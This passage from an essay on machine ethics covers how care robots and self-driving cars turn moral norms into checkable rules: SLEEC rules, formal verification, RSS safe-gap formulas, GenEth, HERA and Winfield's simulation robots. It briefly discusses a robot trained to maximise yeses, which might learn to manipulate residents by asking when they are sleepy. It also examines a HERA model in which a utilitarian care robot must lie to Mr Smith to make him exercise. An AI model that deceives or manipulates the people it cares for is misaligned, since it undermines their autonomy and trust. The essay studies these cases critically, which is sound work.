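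A repair can get lost at this stage. Calinescu and colleagues write that the guardrail for R3′ prevents an emergency call unless humanAssents holds or a higher-priority trigger, such as the smoke alarm, applies. Taken literally, that sentence restores the original fault, because an unconscious person doesn't assent. It is probably a loose summary, but a programmer who worked from it instead of the rule would build a robot that doesn't call for help when someone is unconscious, so the design needs checking too.

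For this last check, engineers describe the robot's behaviour in a diagram language called RoboChart. Software translates the diagram into tock-CSP, and a checker tries to prove that the design obeys every rule. If the design breaks a rule, the checker gives an example of how.

In one version of ALMI's design, the engineers have accidentally told the robot to finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The checker produces a sequence in which the robot tells the user about the meal and starts fetching ingredients, and then the user falls. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the ingredients and two more to check for assent and call, a total of five minutes when R3 allows four. Each part of this design looks reasonable alone, and a tester who only tried falls while the robot was idle would never find the fault.

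Once the design passes, other software can turn the diagram into code for a simulation or a real robot, so that fewer mistakes are made in implementing the verified design. But the proof covers only what the robot does after an event such as HumanOnFloor occurs in the model. If the camera misses a man lying behind the sofa, the event never occurs, and the robot does nothing while still complying with R3. Verification can therefore show that the robot responds correctly to what it detects, but the team still has to test whether it detects the right things, because the tests of moral sensitivity give little reason to assume that it does.

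### Why no check proves that the rules are complete

A set of rules can pass every check and still leave out something important, partly because LEGOS-SLEEC tests for insufficiency only against the concerns that people have listed. If nobody thinks of a fallen user who refuses help and then passes out, the software won't flag that case. Feng and colleagues say that it also doesn't check for every kind of situational conflict.

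The rules are also limited by their vocabulary. For example, the man on the floor who has hit his head is confused, but he is awake and tells the robot not to call anyone. Under R3′ he is responsive and doesn't assent, so the robot treats his refusal like anyone else's. ALMI's printed rules have no measure for confusion. Without one, the team can't write down the concern that the robot might leave a confused person without help, so checking the rules logically won't reveal the problem.

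Townsend and colleagues think that adding exceptions is an inherently incomplete task. A rule that contained every exception would be impossibly long, and nobody could learn or use it. Like Calinescu and colleagues, they quote Alan Turing's remark that nobody can produce rules for what a person should do in every conceivable set of circumstances. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) likewise says that what people find obviously reasonable in a given situation is very difficult to state as requirements for a machine.

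The people who developed SLEEC rules largely agree with the sceptics that a handwritten list will have gaps, but they disagree about what follows. For a robot with a fixed job, the gaps may be few and harmless enough for the rules to be worth having. Whether they are depends on the robot and the home, and can't be determined by the checks alone.

A team also needs to know when to stop adding exceptions. Townsend and colleagues suggest stopping when further work wouldn't increase anyone's confidence, but a group can become confident because it has run out of ideas. Calinescu and colleagues call for formal stopping criteria, which would be better, though nobody seems to have any yet. In the meantime, a team could bring in new people, such as night-shift carers or relatives of someone who has had a bad fall, and count the new exceptions they find. If the new group still finds ten in an afternoon,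 the rules aren't ready.

### Cancelling the robot

Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling a project as a positive outcome if the team can't complete one of the five stages, even after going back to earlier ones. The stakeholders may never agree on the rules, or the rules may require an ability that is too expensive or that nobody knows how to build. The team may also remove a troubling ability, such as using a camera in the bedroom, and find that the robot is no longer very useful.

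This could happen with ALMI's second fault. R3′ works only if the robot can tell a man who is ignoring it from a man who has passed out. If no affordable sensor can do this reliably, the team could either lift the ban on calls, so that the robot overrides every refusal, or keep the ban and accept that the robot will sometimes abandon an unconscious person. If the stakeholders find both options unacceptable, the robot shouldn't respond to falls at all. If people would buy it mainly for that purpose, the project should end.

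Because this process can end in a decision to cancel the robot, it answers part of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's worry that machine ethicists assume moral robots must be built. But the company that paid for the robot will often run the process, and it has strong reasons to decide that a doubtful measure is good enough. Calinescu and colleagues give no example of a team cancelling a robot in this way. The option to cancel would be more credible if someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a hospital's ethics committee, could also stop the project.

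Cancelling can also do harm. Without the robot, a man who lives alone may fall and lie on the floor until his daughter visits on Sunday. A robot with imperfect rules could be much better for him than no robot, or it could be worse if his family visits less often because they trust it. The team should therefore compare the robot with the care he would get without it, which may be only an alarm button on a cord or a neighbour with a key.

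## Turning value-laden words into conditions a robot can check

Every "when" and "unless" in a SLEEC rule needs a condition that a robot can check. A robot can detect a smoke alarm or a person on the floor fairly easily. But the norms behind the rules contain words like "dignity", "harm" and "careful", and no sensor detects dignity. A team can replace such a word with a signal or a formula, or leave it in the rule and have a person or a trained model decide whether it applies when the robot needs an answer.

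### Why the words resist definition

The philosopher Bernard Williams called value-laden concepts like "careful" thick, in contrast to thin ones like "good" and "wrong", which evaluate without describing much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, philosophers are mainly interested in how thick concepts combine evaluation with description. They disagree about whether the two are separable.

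If a word's description can be separated from the approval it expresses, an engineer can keep only the description. A robot that lifts patients might then count as careful if it is slow and gentle. That works for getting a patient out of bed. But if she is choking, a careful nurse moves fast and may hit her hard on the back. Anyone who had learned only the description would get this case wrong. McDowell argued that nobody can write kindness down as rules. He also doubted that an outsider who didn't share the concerns behind a thick word could predict how its users would apply it to new cases.

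Defenders of separation can reply that the description is longer than "slow and gentle". Perhaps careful people move as fast as the patient's condition requires and no more roughly than necessary. But "requires" and "necessary" reintroduce evaluation, because they depend on what would be bad for the patient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* still lists the relation between evaluation and description as disputed. Philosophers long argued about it without data on how people ordinarily use these words, which Willemsen and Reuter set out to provide in *Separability and the Effect of Valence. An Empirical Study of Thick Concepts*.

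This dispute matters less to a robot's designers than it may seem. They need a description that fits what "careful" means in the lifts their robot will do. It can be useless for surgeons or accountants. Even if McDowell is right about the whole concept, the part that one ward uses could be regular enough to write down.

A different difficulty affects purely descriptive words too. In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most empirical concepts have what he called open texture. As Margalit puts it in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can settle how a term applies in all possible situations, because nobody can envisage them all. Unlike a vague word such as "warm", which already has borderline cases, a word with open texture may seem clear until something unexpected happens. For example, "undressed" seems clear in a rule about opening curtains until the user puts on a swimming costume.

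The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea of open texture to law. His example, which Bix (1991) discusses, is the rule "No vehicles in the park". The rule has a core of plain meaning that excludes cars, but somebody has to decide whether it also excludes a bicycle or a child's pedal car. Hart thought open texture meant that legal rules must always remain open to new exceptions. Schauer (2011) argues in *On the Open Texture of Law* that open texture doesn't imply this.

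Schauer's point is useful to engineers. A robot's designers can decide in advance to apply a rule to the letter and accept some silly results. For example, a robot could treat everyone lying on the floor as having fallen, even if it sometimes interrupts a man doing yoga. That is a sensible choice when an unnecessary response does little harm and a missed one could be fatal.

### Spoken assent as a proxy for autonomy

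SLEEC rules often use spoken assent as a proxy for autonomy. The robot asks a question, and speech recognition converts the user's answer to true or false. This is much better than ignoring what the user wants, but spoken assent and free choice can each occur without the other.

Confusion is the most familiar problem. A woman with dementia may agree to a bath because she thinks the robot has offered her a drink. Pressure is harder to detect because the resident understands the offer and clearly agrees to it. If her son is by the bed and has just told her not to be difficult, the robot will hear the same "yes" as if she were alone. Residents may also agree to everything because they fear losing their place in the home.

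The meaning of silence depends on the situation. ALMI's original rule about falls treated it as a refusal, which was dangerous for an unconscious man. But if a woman doesn't reply when the robot asks whether it may open her curtains, the robot should leave them closed. She may also have told the robot yesterday never to wake her before nine. A robot that considers only her latest answer will ignore that instruction, even though it is the clearest choice she has made.

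Designers can improve the proxy by having the robot ask her to say in her own words what is about to happen, or ask again once her son has left. These checks would catch some false assents, but a stricter proxy for one value can damage another. If the robot makes a lucid woman explain every morning what getting dressed involves, it protects her autonomy but insults her.

A proxy also becomes less reliable if the robot's makers reward the robot for satisfying it. A robot trained to get as many yeses as possible may learn to get them in ways that reduce autonomy, such as asking when people are sleepy or phrasing its questions so that refusing feels rude.

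To find out whether a proxy is good enough, a team can compare it with the judgement of people who know the users. Suppose a robot offers 200 times to help residents wash, and records 170 yeses and 30 refusals. Nurses then review the recordings. They judge that 15 of the yeses weren't real choices, and that 10 of the refusals were actually nods the robot had missed. About 9 percent of its yeses and a third of its refusals are therefore wrong. The smaller percentage is the more serious one here, because washing someone against her will is much worse than making her wait for a nurse. In a rule about calling an ambulance, the missed yeses might be worse. (These numbers are invented, but a care home could collect real ones in a few weeks.)

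### A formula for careful driving

The best-known attempt to replace a value-laden word with mathematics comes from work on self-driving cars. Tort law requires people to take "reasonable care" when their actions could harm others. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) turn an interpretation of this duty into a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a driving technology company. They want the model to match how people understand the law, to let cars drive without blocking traffic, and to let engineers prove that a car obeys the model.

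"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" starts from five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind. Two others forbid cutting in "recklessly" and tell the driver to be "careful" where visibility is limited. These value-laden words then have to be replaced with mathematical conditions.

The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. The worst that the front car can reasonably do is brake hard without warning. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may even be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes. The safe gap is the shortest one that prevents a collision if all this happens:

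- *d* = *r* *t* + ½ *a* *t*² + (*r* + *a* *t*)² / (2*b*) − *f*² / (2*B*)

Here *r* and *f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *t* is the response time, and *a* is the most the rear car will accelerate before it responds. *B* is the hardest braking assumed for the front car, and *b* is the braking the rear car must achieve. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 3 m/s², a *B* of 8 m/s² and a *b* of 4 m/s². In the first second, the rear car speeds up to 23 m/s and covers 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 metres. It then needs 23² / 8 ≈ 66.1 metres to stop, for a total of 87.6 metres. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres, so the rear car must stay about 63 metres behind. If *b* is 6 m/s² instead, the rear car stops in 44.1 metres after responding, and the safe gap falls to about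 41 metres.

The table shows how much depends on these two braking figures. The last column gives the number of cars one lane could carry per hour if every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the safe gap.

| Promised braking, rear car | Hardest expected braking, front car | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 63 m | 1,070 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 41 m | 1,600 |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 54 m | 1,220 |
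| 4 m/s² | unlimited | 88 m | 780 |

If the gap gets too short, the rear car has to respond within time *t* and then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a proof, built with theorem-proving software, that the model prevents collisions between cars travelling in line.

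But the proof holds for both a 63-metre gap and a 41-metre gap, so it can't be used to decide which is careful. That value judgement is now made in choosing the parameters. A high *b* lets more people use the road, but it requires the car to brake so hard that it may hurt a frail passenger, and the car may not manage this in the wet. A low *B* also saves space, but it leads to occasional crashes. In the third row of the table, if the front car actually brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 6, the rear car can hit it at about 29 km/h.

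Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, noting that with unlimited *B*, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as permitting assertive driving but not aggressive driving, and treats both notions as social because they depend on what a particular society accepts. The same gap between cars may therefore seem careful in one city and timid in another.

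The formula also leaves out some of what people mean by "careful". It contains only speeds, a time, and rates of acceleration and braking, so it gives the same gap behind a steady driver as behind one who is swerving across the lane. A careful person would leave the swerving driver more room. Engineers could add a term for swerving, but only if they think of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used their ordinary grasp of responsibility to make a similar correction to the definition meant to replace it. They considered blaming the rear car whenever it hits the one in front, then noticed that this gives the wrong answer if the front car has rolled backwards down a hill.

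### Leaving the word to a person or a model

A team can also leave the value-laden word undefined and have someone decide whether it applies when the situation arises. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, did this in some of the nine rules they wrote for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes keep to their exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre.

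One group of rules covers the start of a training session. If the patient cares about privacy, the robot closes the door. If the room is too warm, it asks for permission to keep the door open. Training begins if the patient agrees. Otherwise, the robot closes the door, doesn't start the session and alerts a nurse, who deals with the consequences. The team defined "too warm" as 26 °C or above. They let the patient decide whether privacy matters more than heat instead of trying to calculate it.

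Asking a person keeps more of the word's meaning than a proxy or a formula could, because the patient knows things about her own privacy that no designer does. But it works only if someone is there to answer, and each question interrupts them. Different nurses will apply different standards, so a patient's treatment may depend on who is on shift.

Sometimes a rule contains a word that no one has clearly been assigned to apply. At mealtimes, the same robot must "gently wake up" a sleeping patient. The rule doesn't define "gently", so unless someone else does, the programmer who sets the robot's voice volume will, perhaps without realising that this is a moral decision.

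The robot could use a trained model, rather than a person, to judge whether the patient looks distressed or whether an action would be undignified. The model would give a result at once, however often the robot used it. Dancy thought American law was right to leave "negligent" to juries, which judge each case after the event and have days to hear both sides. A model might also seem to judge case by case, but it has to do so before the robot acts, using only what the camera happened to record. Its standard also comes from the people who labelled its training data, and patients can't read that standard and object to it.

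Testing is also a problem, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use it to argue for explicit models in driving. They put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving. A car with exactly that rate would still have about a 37 percent chance of driving a million hours without a fatal accident, so such a record proves little. They estimate that developers would have to drive a car some thirty billion miles to show that it is a thousand times safer than people, and would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software. Errors about dignity are presumably much more common than fatal crashes, so testers would need fewer cases to find them. But these errors are less obvious than a crash, and somebody would have to judge whether each patient was treated with dignity.

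### Four experts on one consent rule

People who agree on what a robot should do can still disagree about which value the action serves. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts about their rules, one at a time. Under one rule, the robot shares a patient's training or medical data on request unless the patient hasn't consented or the person asking isn't authorised, in which case it refuses and explains why.

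The researchers had listed the exception as serving autonomy, because it depends on the patient's consent. One expert objected that it reflects a legal requirement and doesn't promote autonomy. Two others thought it does preserve autonomy. The fourth pointed out that the rule involves both the patient and the person asking, so a principle might apply to one of them or to both. The researchers followed the first expert and listed the exception under privacy. In response to the fourth, they also noted whom each principle protects.

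The label affects how people will extend the rule to new cases, even though the robot behaves the same way here whichever expert is right. Suppose the law changes so that researchers may use patients' data without asking them. If the exception exists only to comply with the law, the team should now let the robot share the data, but if it protects autonomy, a patient's refusal still counts. Or suppose a patient signed a valid consent form last year and today tells the robot not to show her results to her brother. The robot might be allowed to show them under the legal reading, but would not be under the autonomy reading.

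Four people are too few to show how common such disagreements are. All four were academics in fields related to computer science who had published on SLEEC rules, and no patients or nurses took part, so the group was probably more alike than the people in a rehabilitation centre. Even so, they disagreed about what "autonomy" means. They still generally rated the rules themselves as correct and effective, and asked mostly for clarifications. A team can therefore often agree on a rule without agreeing on the meaning of the value term it is based on.

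### Where the choices enter a formal model

Translating a moral theory into logic doesn't remove these choices either. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, formalised three ethical approaches and then listed the places where they had relied on their own judgement. Their main example is a military drone on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which would save the civilians but destroy the drone and leave the factory in danger, or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, in which case the missile harms the civilians.

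One approach, the doctrine of double effect, allows an action with bad effects if the action isn't bad in itself, the bad effects aren't a means to the good ones, and the harm is proportionate to the good. To apply the last condition, the program must compare the harm to the civilians with three good results of carrying on: the drone survives, it completes its mission, and the factory is safe. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the harm is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone.

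The program then needs a way to combine these comparisons. One method requires each harm to be proportionate to at least one of the good results. The factory satisfies this, so carrying on is acceptable. Another method requires each good result to have some harm that is proportionate to it. The drone's survival fails this test, so carrying on is unacceptable. The values placed on the factory, the drone and the civilians are the same under both methods, so the verdict depends on which method is used. That choice looks like a technical detail, and a programmer might make it without consulting anyone.

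The labels matter just as much. The program forbids the drone from blocking the missile because it counts the drone's destruction as both a bad effect and the means of saving the civilians. If the designers stopped counting the loss of a machine as bad in itself, the same program would allow it. Bonnemains and colleagues wonder whether people should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger.

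They also find subjective choices in selecting and calibrating sensors, deciding which facts the program represents, and ranking different kinds of good. For instance, they rank people above goods, so that any harm to a person outweighs any loss of property. Still, in their view, the great advantage of a formal model is that it shows where the subjective choices are. This seems right, at least for people who can read the model. A patient can easily object to 26 °C but would need a lot of help to object to an aggregation criterion.

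### Who should set the parameters

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to fix the parameters of RSS, with good reason, because each car's safety depends on assumptions about other cars. A car programmed to assume that nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s² is safe only if the driver in front keeps to that limit, which no manufacturer can ensure alone. Manufacturers also have a commercial interest in shorter gaps, because buyers may dislike a car that other drivers keep cutting in front of.

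But a regulator that only sets the numbers in a company's formula accepts the company's choice of which numbers matter. It should also be free to require a different formula, such as one that leaves extra room behind an erratic driver.

In a care home, it makes more sense to give the most say to the people who would suffer from a mistake. A patient could choose the temperature at which the robot offers to open the door, within limits set by a doctor. If the threshold for calling a nurse is too high, patients may lie in pain, and if it is too low, nurses will be running to false alarms. Both groups should therefore help set it, and the company that pays for answering the calls shouldn't set it alone.

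### Whether a narrow task settles the meaning

"Careful" is much easier to define for a narrow task. People who could never agree on a general definition will agree that driving five metres behind another car at 72 km/h isn't careful, and that driving a hundred metres behind is. Most of their disagreement will be about the distances in between, which they can argue about using evidence on crashes, injuries and traffic. That is easier than arguing about what the word means.

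"Dignity" is harder to turn into a condition a robot can check. Suppose a woman needs twenty minutes to do up her own buttons, and a robot could do it in one. Some people would find it humiliating to be dressed by the robot, while others would find it more humiliating to struggle in front of it. Narrowing the task from care to dressing, and from dressing to buttons, doesn't reduce this disagreement. A compromise rule that has the robot wait five minutes before helping would give both kinds of person something they don't want. The robot would do better to ask her which she prefers and remember the answer.

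To test whether a word like "dignity" can be defined for its robot's task, a team could collect fifty recordings of the task and ask residents, carers and relatives, separately, which ones show the patient being treated with dignity. If all three groups agree on nearly every recording, a definition that reproduces their answers is probably good enough for that job, at least until the robot meets a situation unlike any in the recordings. If the carers agree with one another but the residents disagree with them, a definition based on the carers' answers would only hide the dispute.

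## Norms from cases, from ethical theories and from simulated outcomes

People's verdicts on particular recordings can test a definition, but they could also supply a robot's norms. The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson ask ethicists to judge particular cases, and a program then finds a principle that fits the verdicts. Other researchers start from ethical theories and calculate what each one permits, or have the robot simulate the outcomes of its actions before choosing. Unlike SLEEC rules, these methods don't require a team to write a separate response for every situation.

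### A principle for medication reminders

The Andersons think that ethical decisions involve balancing prima facie duties, which people should fulfil unless another duty overrides them. For example, people should keep their promises, but should break a trivial one if doing so prevents a lot of harm. A list of these duties doesn't settle which should take priority when they conflict. The Andersons explain in Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that they hoped a computer could help find a principle that does. Their method, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, was to generalise from intuitions about particular cases, test the result on further cases, and repeat.

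*Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' article in Scientific American, describes a robot that follows such a principle. The robot, a small humanoid called Nao, has the job of reminding a patient to take her medicine. It can find her, bring her the medicine, talk to her and email an overseer, usually a doctor. It has three duties: to prevent the harm a missed dose could cause, to make sure she gets the benefit of the medicine, and to respect her autonomy.

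The doctor tells the robot when the dose is due, the most harm that could come from missing it, the most good that could come from taking it, and how long that harm would take to occur or that benefit to disappear. The robot uses this information to calculate how far each duty is satisfied or violated, and it updates the results as time passes. The program learned the principle that the robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to do the patient good.

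Suppose a woman refuses a tablet that was due at eight in the morning. The scores below are invented and run from −2 (a severe violation of the duty) to +2 (full satisfaction).

| Time | Robot's option | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 am | Accept her refusal | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| 9 am | Challenge it | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 pm | Accept her refusal | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| 1 pm | Challenge it | 0 | +1 | −2 |

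At nine, she would lose some benefit if the robot accepted her refusal, but the loss isn't severe and no harm has begun, so the robot leaves her alone. By one o'clock, accepting it would let her come to some harm, so the robot challenges her. Under the learned principle, a small harm outweighs any amount of autonomy. A robot that simply added up the scores would still leave her alone, since accepting totals 0 and challenging totals −1.

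That ranking is open to dispute, because the Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult, and many people think a competent adult may refuse medicine even when this will harm her. The principle is easier to accept because this robot can only challenge her by reminding her again or emailing the doctor. The same principle would be alarming if the robot could hide the tablet in her food.

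The article doesn't report how many cases the principle is based on. MedEthEx, an earlier program by the Andersons for a medical dilemma that also involved three duties, learned its principle from just four cases. Its scoring allowed only 18 possible cases, and the principle covered the other 14. An ethicist could check all 18 by hand, so four cases may well be enough.

### When four cases are too few

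A larger domain needs more cases. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that helps ethicists develop a principle for any domain they choose. Its worked example is a car that must decide whether to take control from its driver. The table gives six cases with the ethicists' verdicts. The numbers show how much better the preferred action does on each duty than the alternative, so a negative number means the preferred action does worse.

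| Case | Verdict | Avoid collision | Stay in lane | Respect autonomy | Keep to speed limit | Prevent harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
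| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a car close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. Driver is far over the speed limit for no good reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and isn't braking | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The program starts with a principle under which all actions are equally good. This wrongly approves the rejected action in each case, so the program sets minimum scores and raises them until the principle approves none of the rejected actions. If this also rules out an action the ethicists preferred, the program adds another set of minimums, and an action has to meet only one of the sets.

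After the first four cases, the principle prefers an action to its alternative if at least one of these is true:

- It is at least 1 point better at staying in lane.
- It is at least 1 point better at avoiding a collision.
- It is no more than 1 point worse at staying in lane, no more than 1 point worse at respecting autonomy, and no more than 3 points worse at preventing harm.

In case 6, a car following this principle would leave the driver in control and let him run the person over. Leaving him in control is 2 points better for autonomy, no worse for lane-keeping, and 2 points worse for preventing harm, so it meets the third condition. Taking control meets none of the three. The principle would also give the wrong answer in case 5.

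Once the ethicists enter these two cases, the program has to revise the principle until it gets both right, so the method can correct such errors as long as somebody thinks of the case that reveals them. But the four-case principle fit everything the ethicists had entered, so they could not tell from it that a disastrous gap remained.

The program does help find missing features. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, it reports a contradiction. The ethicists then have to change a verdict, name a morally relevant feature they had left out, or use a finer scale. In Case 4, for example, the danger was greater than in the earlier cases, so they had to widen the scale for harm. When ethicists disagree, the program can show whether they differ over which features matter, how strongly those features are present, or how much weight they deserve.

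Anderson and Anderson want a consensus of ethicists to supply the verdicts, and they think machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists disagree. They expect agreement to be common, partly because people agree more readily about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another. Agreement seems plausible for reminders. It is less clear why only ethicists should supply the verdicts. The philosophers in Kilov and colleagues' experiments were no better than lay people at finding the relevant features of a story, so patients and nurses could judge the cases too.

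The Andersons say they verified GenEth's principles in several domains with an "Ethical Turing Test". But GenEth only handles cases whose features somebody has already identified and scored, while a robot has to score them itself from what it perceives.

Later versions cover more of a robot's day. The Andersons' slides, hosted by Internet2 (2017), describe a care robot with seven duties and six actions. It can charge its battery, remind, engage or warn the patient, notify someone, or look for a task. It detects when its battery is low and when the patient has refused medicine, ignored a warning or not moved for a long time. The robot scores every action on every duty and uses the principle to find the best action. It resembles EthEl, a robot the Andersons had sketched in Scientific American, which leaves its charger and offers residents drinks until someone in distress needs a nurse. The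 Andersons' project website, Machine Ethics, lists later work on how such a robot can explain itself and on using public opinion in policy decisions.

### Two theories and a lie

The Andersons look for a single principle for each domain. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel present their software library HERA (short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), which contains several principles.

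HERA needs a model of each situation. The model lists the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, what the robot intends by each action, and a number for how good or bad each consequence is. HERA then checks each action against utilitarianism, the doctrine of double effect (which Bonnemains and colleagues also formalised) and a few other principles.

In one example, a care robot is supposed to get an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise, but he isn't interested. The robot could falsely tell him that it will end up in the junkyard unless he exercises. In the model, the lie causes a false belief, which motivates him, so he exercises and becomes healthy. The false belief has a value of −1, being healthy +5 and being unhealthy −5.

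Utilitarianism permits whichever action has the highest total. Lying gives −1 + 5 = 4, and not lying gives −5, so the robot must lie. The verdict would change only if the false belief had a value below −10.

HERA's version of double effect also has a condition on intention, which the lie meets because the robot intends Mr Smith's health and not the false belief. But the lie fails the condition that nothing bad may be a means to the good result. HERA checks this by removing the false belief from the model and working out what would follow. Without the belief, Mr Smith doesn't exercise and doesn't become healthy. The false belief is therefore a means to his health, and the lie is forbidden, even if the value of his health is raised from 5 to 500.

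A third principle, which Lindner and colleagues base on Pareto dominance, forbids an action only if an alternative is better in some respect and worse in none. Lying is better for Mr Smith's health and worse for the truth of his beliefs, so this principle permits both lying and not lying.

HERA doesn't decide which theory the robot should follow. Lindner and colleagues see disagreement between the theories as useful, because a robot could treat it as a reason to hesitate and ask a person. They also suggest that more people are likely to accept an action that several theories permit.

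However, agreement between theories is weaker evidence than it may seem. In another example, a boat will sink and drown all four people aboard unless the crew throw the biggest one into the sea. All three principles permit this. The doctrine of double effect permits it because the man would drown anyway, so under HERA's test the crew do not cause his death. Many people would still be reluctant to throw him overboard, and the reason for their reluctance can be absent from all three theories because they share one model.

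Lindner and colleagues demonstrated HERA on a robot named IMMANUEL, which can tell a person that the principle of double effect forbids lying because the lie would use a bad means. In their experiments, talking to the robot seemed to help some people become aware of their own moral views. This is a good result for a discussion partner, but it is little evidence of whether a care robot using HERA would treat Mr Smith well.

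The main practical limit is that people have to build the models. As a first step past this limit, Lindner and colleagues let a robot be uncertain about what is good. In their deliberately silly example, the robot is uncertain whether cakes are good and whether killing three people is good, so it gives each of the four possible sets of values a probability of 25 percent. It assumes that people are four times as likely to praise something if it is good. After the robot observes someone praising a cake and someone condemning a death, the probability it gives the correct set of values rises to 64 percent. Under the utilitarian principle, the probability that baking is permissible is then 80 percent, and the probability that killing is permissible is 20 percent.

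A robot should not start out undecided about killing, so designers would still have to fix some values themselves. Lindner and colleagues planned next to have robots acquire whole models by observing people or talking with them. A large language model could probably now draft a model of Mr Smith's case from a description, but somebody would have to check the causes and values in the draft.

### Robots that simulate what will happen

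HERA takes the consequences of an action from a prewritten model, whereas the robots that Alan Winfield and colleagues built in Bristol predict them while operating. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) give a small wheeled robot a simulator that represents the robot itself, its surroundings and anyone else nearby. Every half second, the simulator tries about 30 possible next actions and predicts ten seconds ahead for each.

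The robot then rates the predicted danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In a simplified example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground, and the robot has four options.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right, colliding with the person | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it goes right and bumps into her, which stops her from falling into the hole.

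Taken literally, this rule gives the robot's own safety no weight as soon as its actions make any difference to the person. The robot would drive into the hole to spare her a bump. That may be acceptable for a cheap robot, but not for one carrying a second patient. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, describes the chosen action as having the lowest combined danger, which would be a different rule. Both rules choose the collision in this table. But if the collision were rated 6 instead of 4 for both the person and the robot, a robot that minimised the combined danger would stand still and let her fall.

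### One in danger, then two

In the experiments, other robots stood in for the people, and the hole was a marked area 60 centimetres square. The ethical robot avoided the hole every time when it was alone. When one other robot headed for the hole, the ethical robot left its own path to block it, and succeeded in every run.

In the third set of trials, two robots headed for the hole from the same distance. The ethical robot saved at least one of them in about 58 percent of the 33 runs. It saved one in roughly 16 runs and both in 3, and both robots fell in in the other 14.

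The ethical robot's failures came from making a new decision every half second with no memory of the last one. When the other two robots were in equal danger, it started towards one, switched to the other, and reached neither in time. In one run it could easily have reached the second robot but didn't. Its successes were partly luck, because the robots never started at exactly the same place or time. The simulator therefore sometimes detected danger for one of them first, and the ethical robot went to that one.

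Winfield and colleagues' robot had no rule for choosing between two potential victims, and in 14 runs it saved neither. A robot that tossed a coin and stuck to the result would probably have saved at least one far more often. Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule but decided against it because they thought it needed ethical rather than engineering grounds. They are right that engineers shouldn't quietly decide whom a robot saves, but leaving the rule out was also a choice, and a coin toss treats both potential victims equally.

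Constant re-deciding also helps, because the simulator assumes that the other robot will travel in a straight line. This is never quite true, and frequent updates correct the error as the ethical robot gets closer. A robot should therefore keep updating its predictions but switch plans only for a good reason.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, added something like this when they moved the method to Nao robots. The ethical software imposes the best action only if it scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. This prevents the robot from switching between actions when their scores differ only because of noise. But if two people were in equal danger, neither rescue would score 0.2 higher than the other, so the software would apparently impose neither.

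Vanderelst and Winfield tested a Nao robot on Asimov's laws in four experiments, with a second Nao playing the human. In the first, the robot had no orders and avoided a dangerous place. In the second, it went there because the human ordered it to. In the third, it approached the danger to stop the human from walking into it. In the fourth, it did the same despite orders to go elsewhere, which it then carried out. The robot followed the laws each time, but the second experiment also illustrates an objection the Andersons had raised to them. The laws oblige a robot to obey even when bullies order it to dismantle itself, as they do in one of Asimov's stories. Vanderelst and Winfield use the laws only to demonstrate the method and don't claim that robots should follow them.

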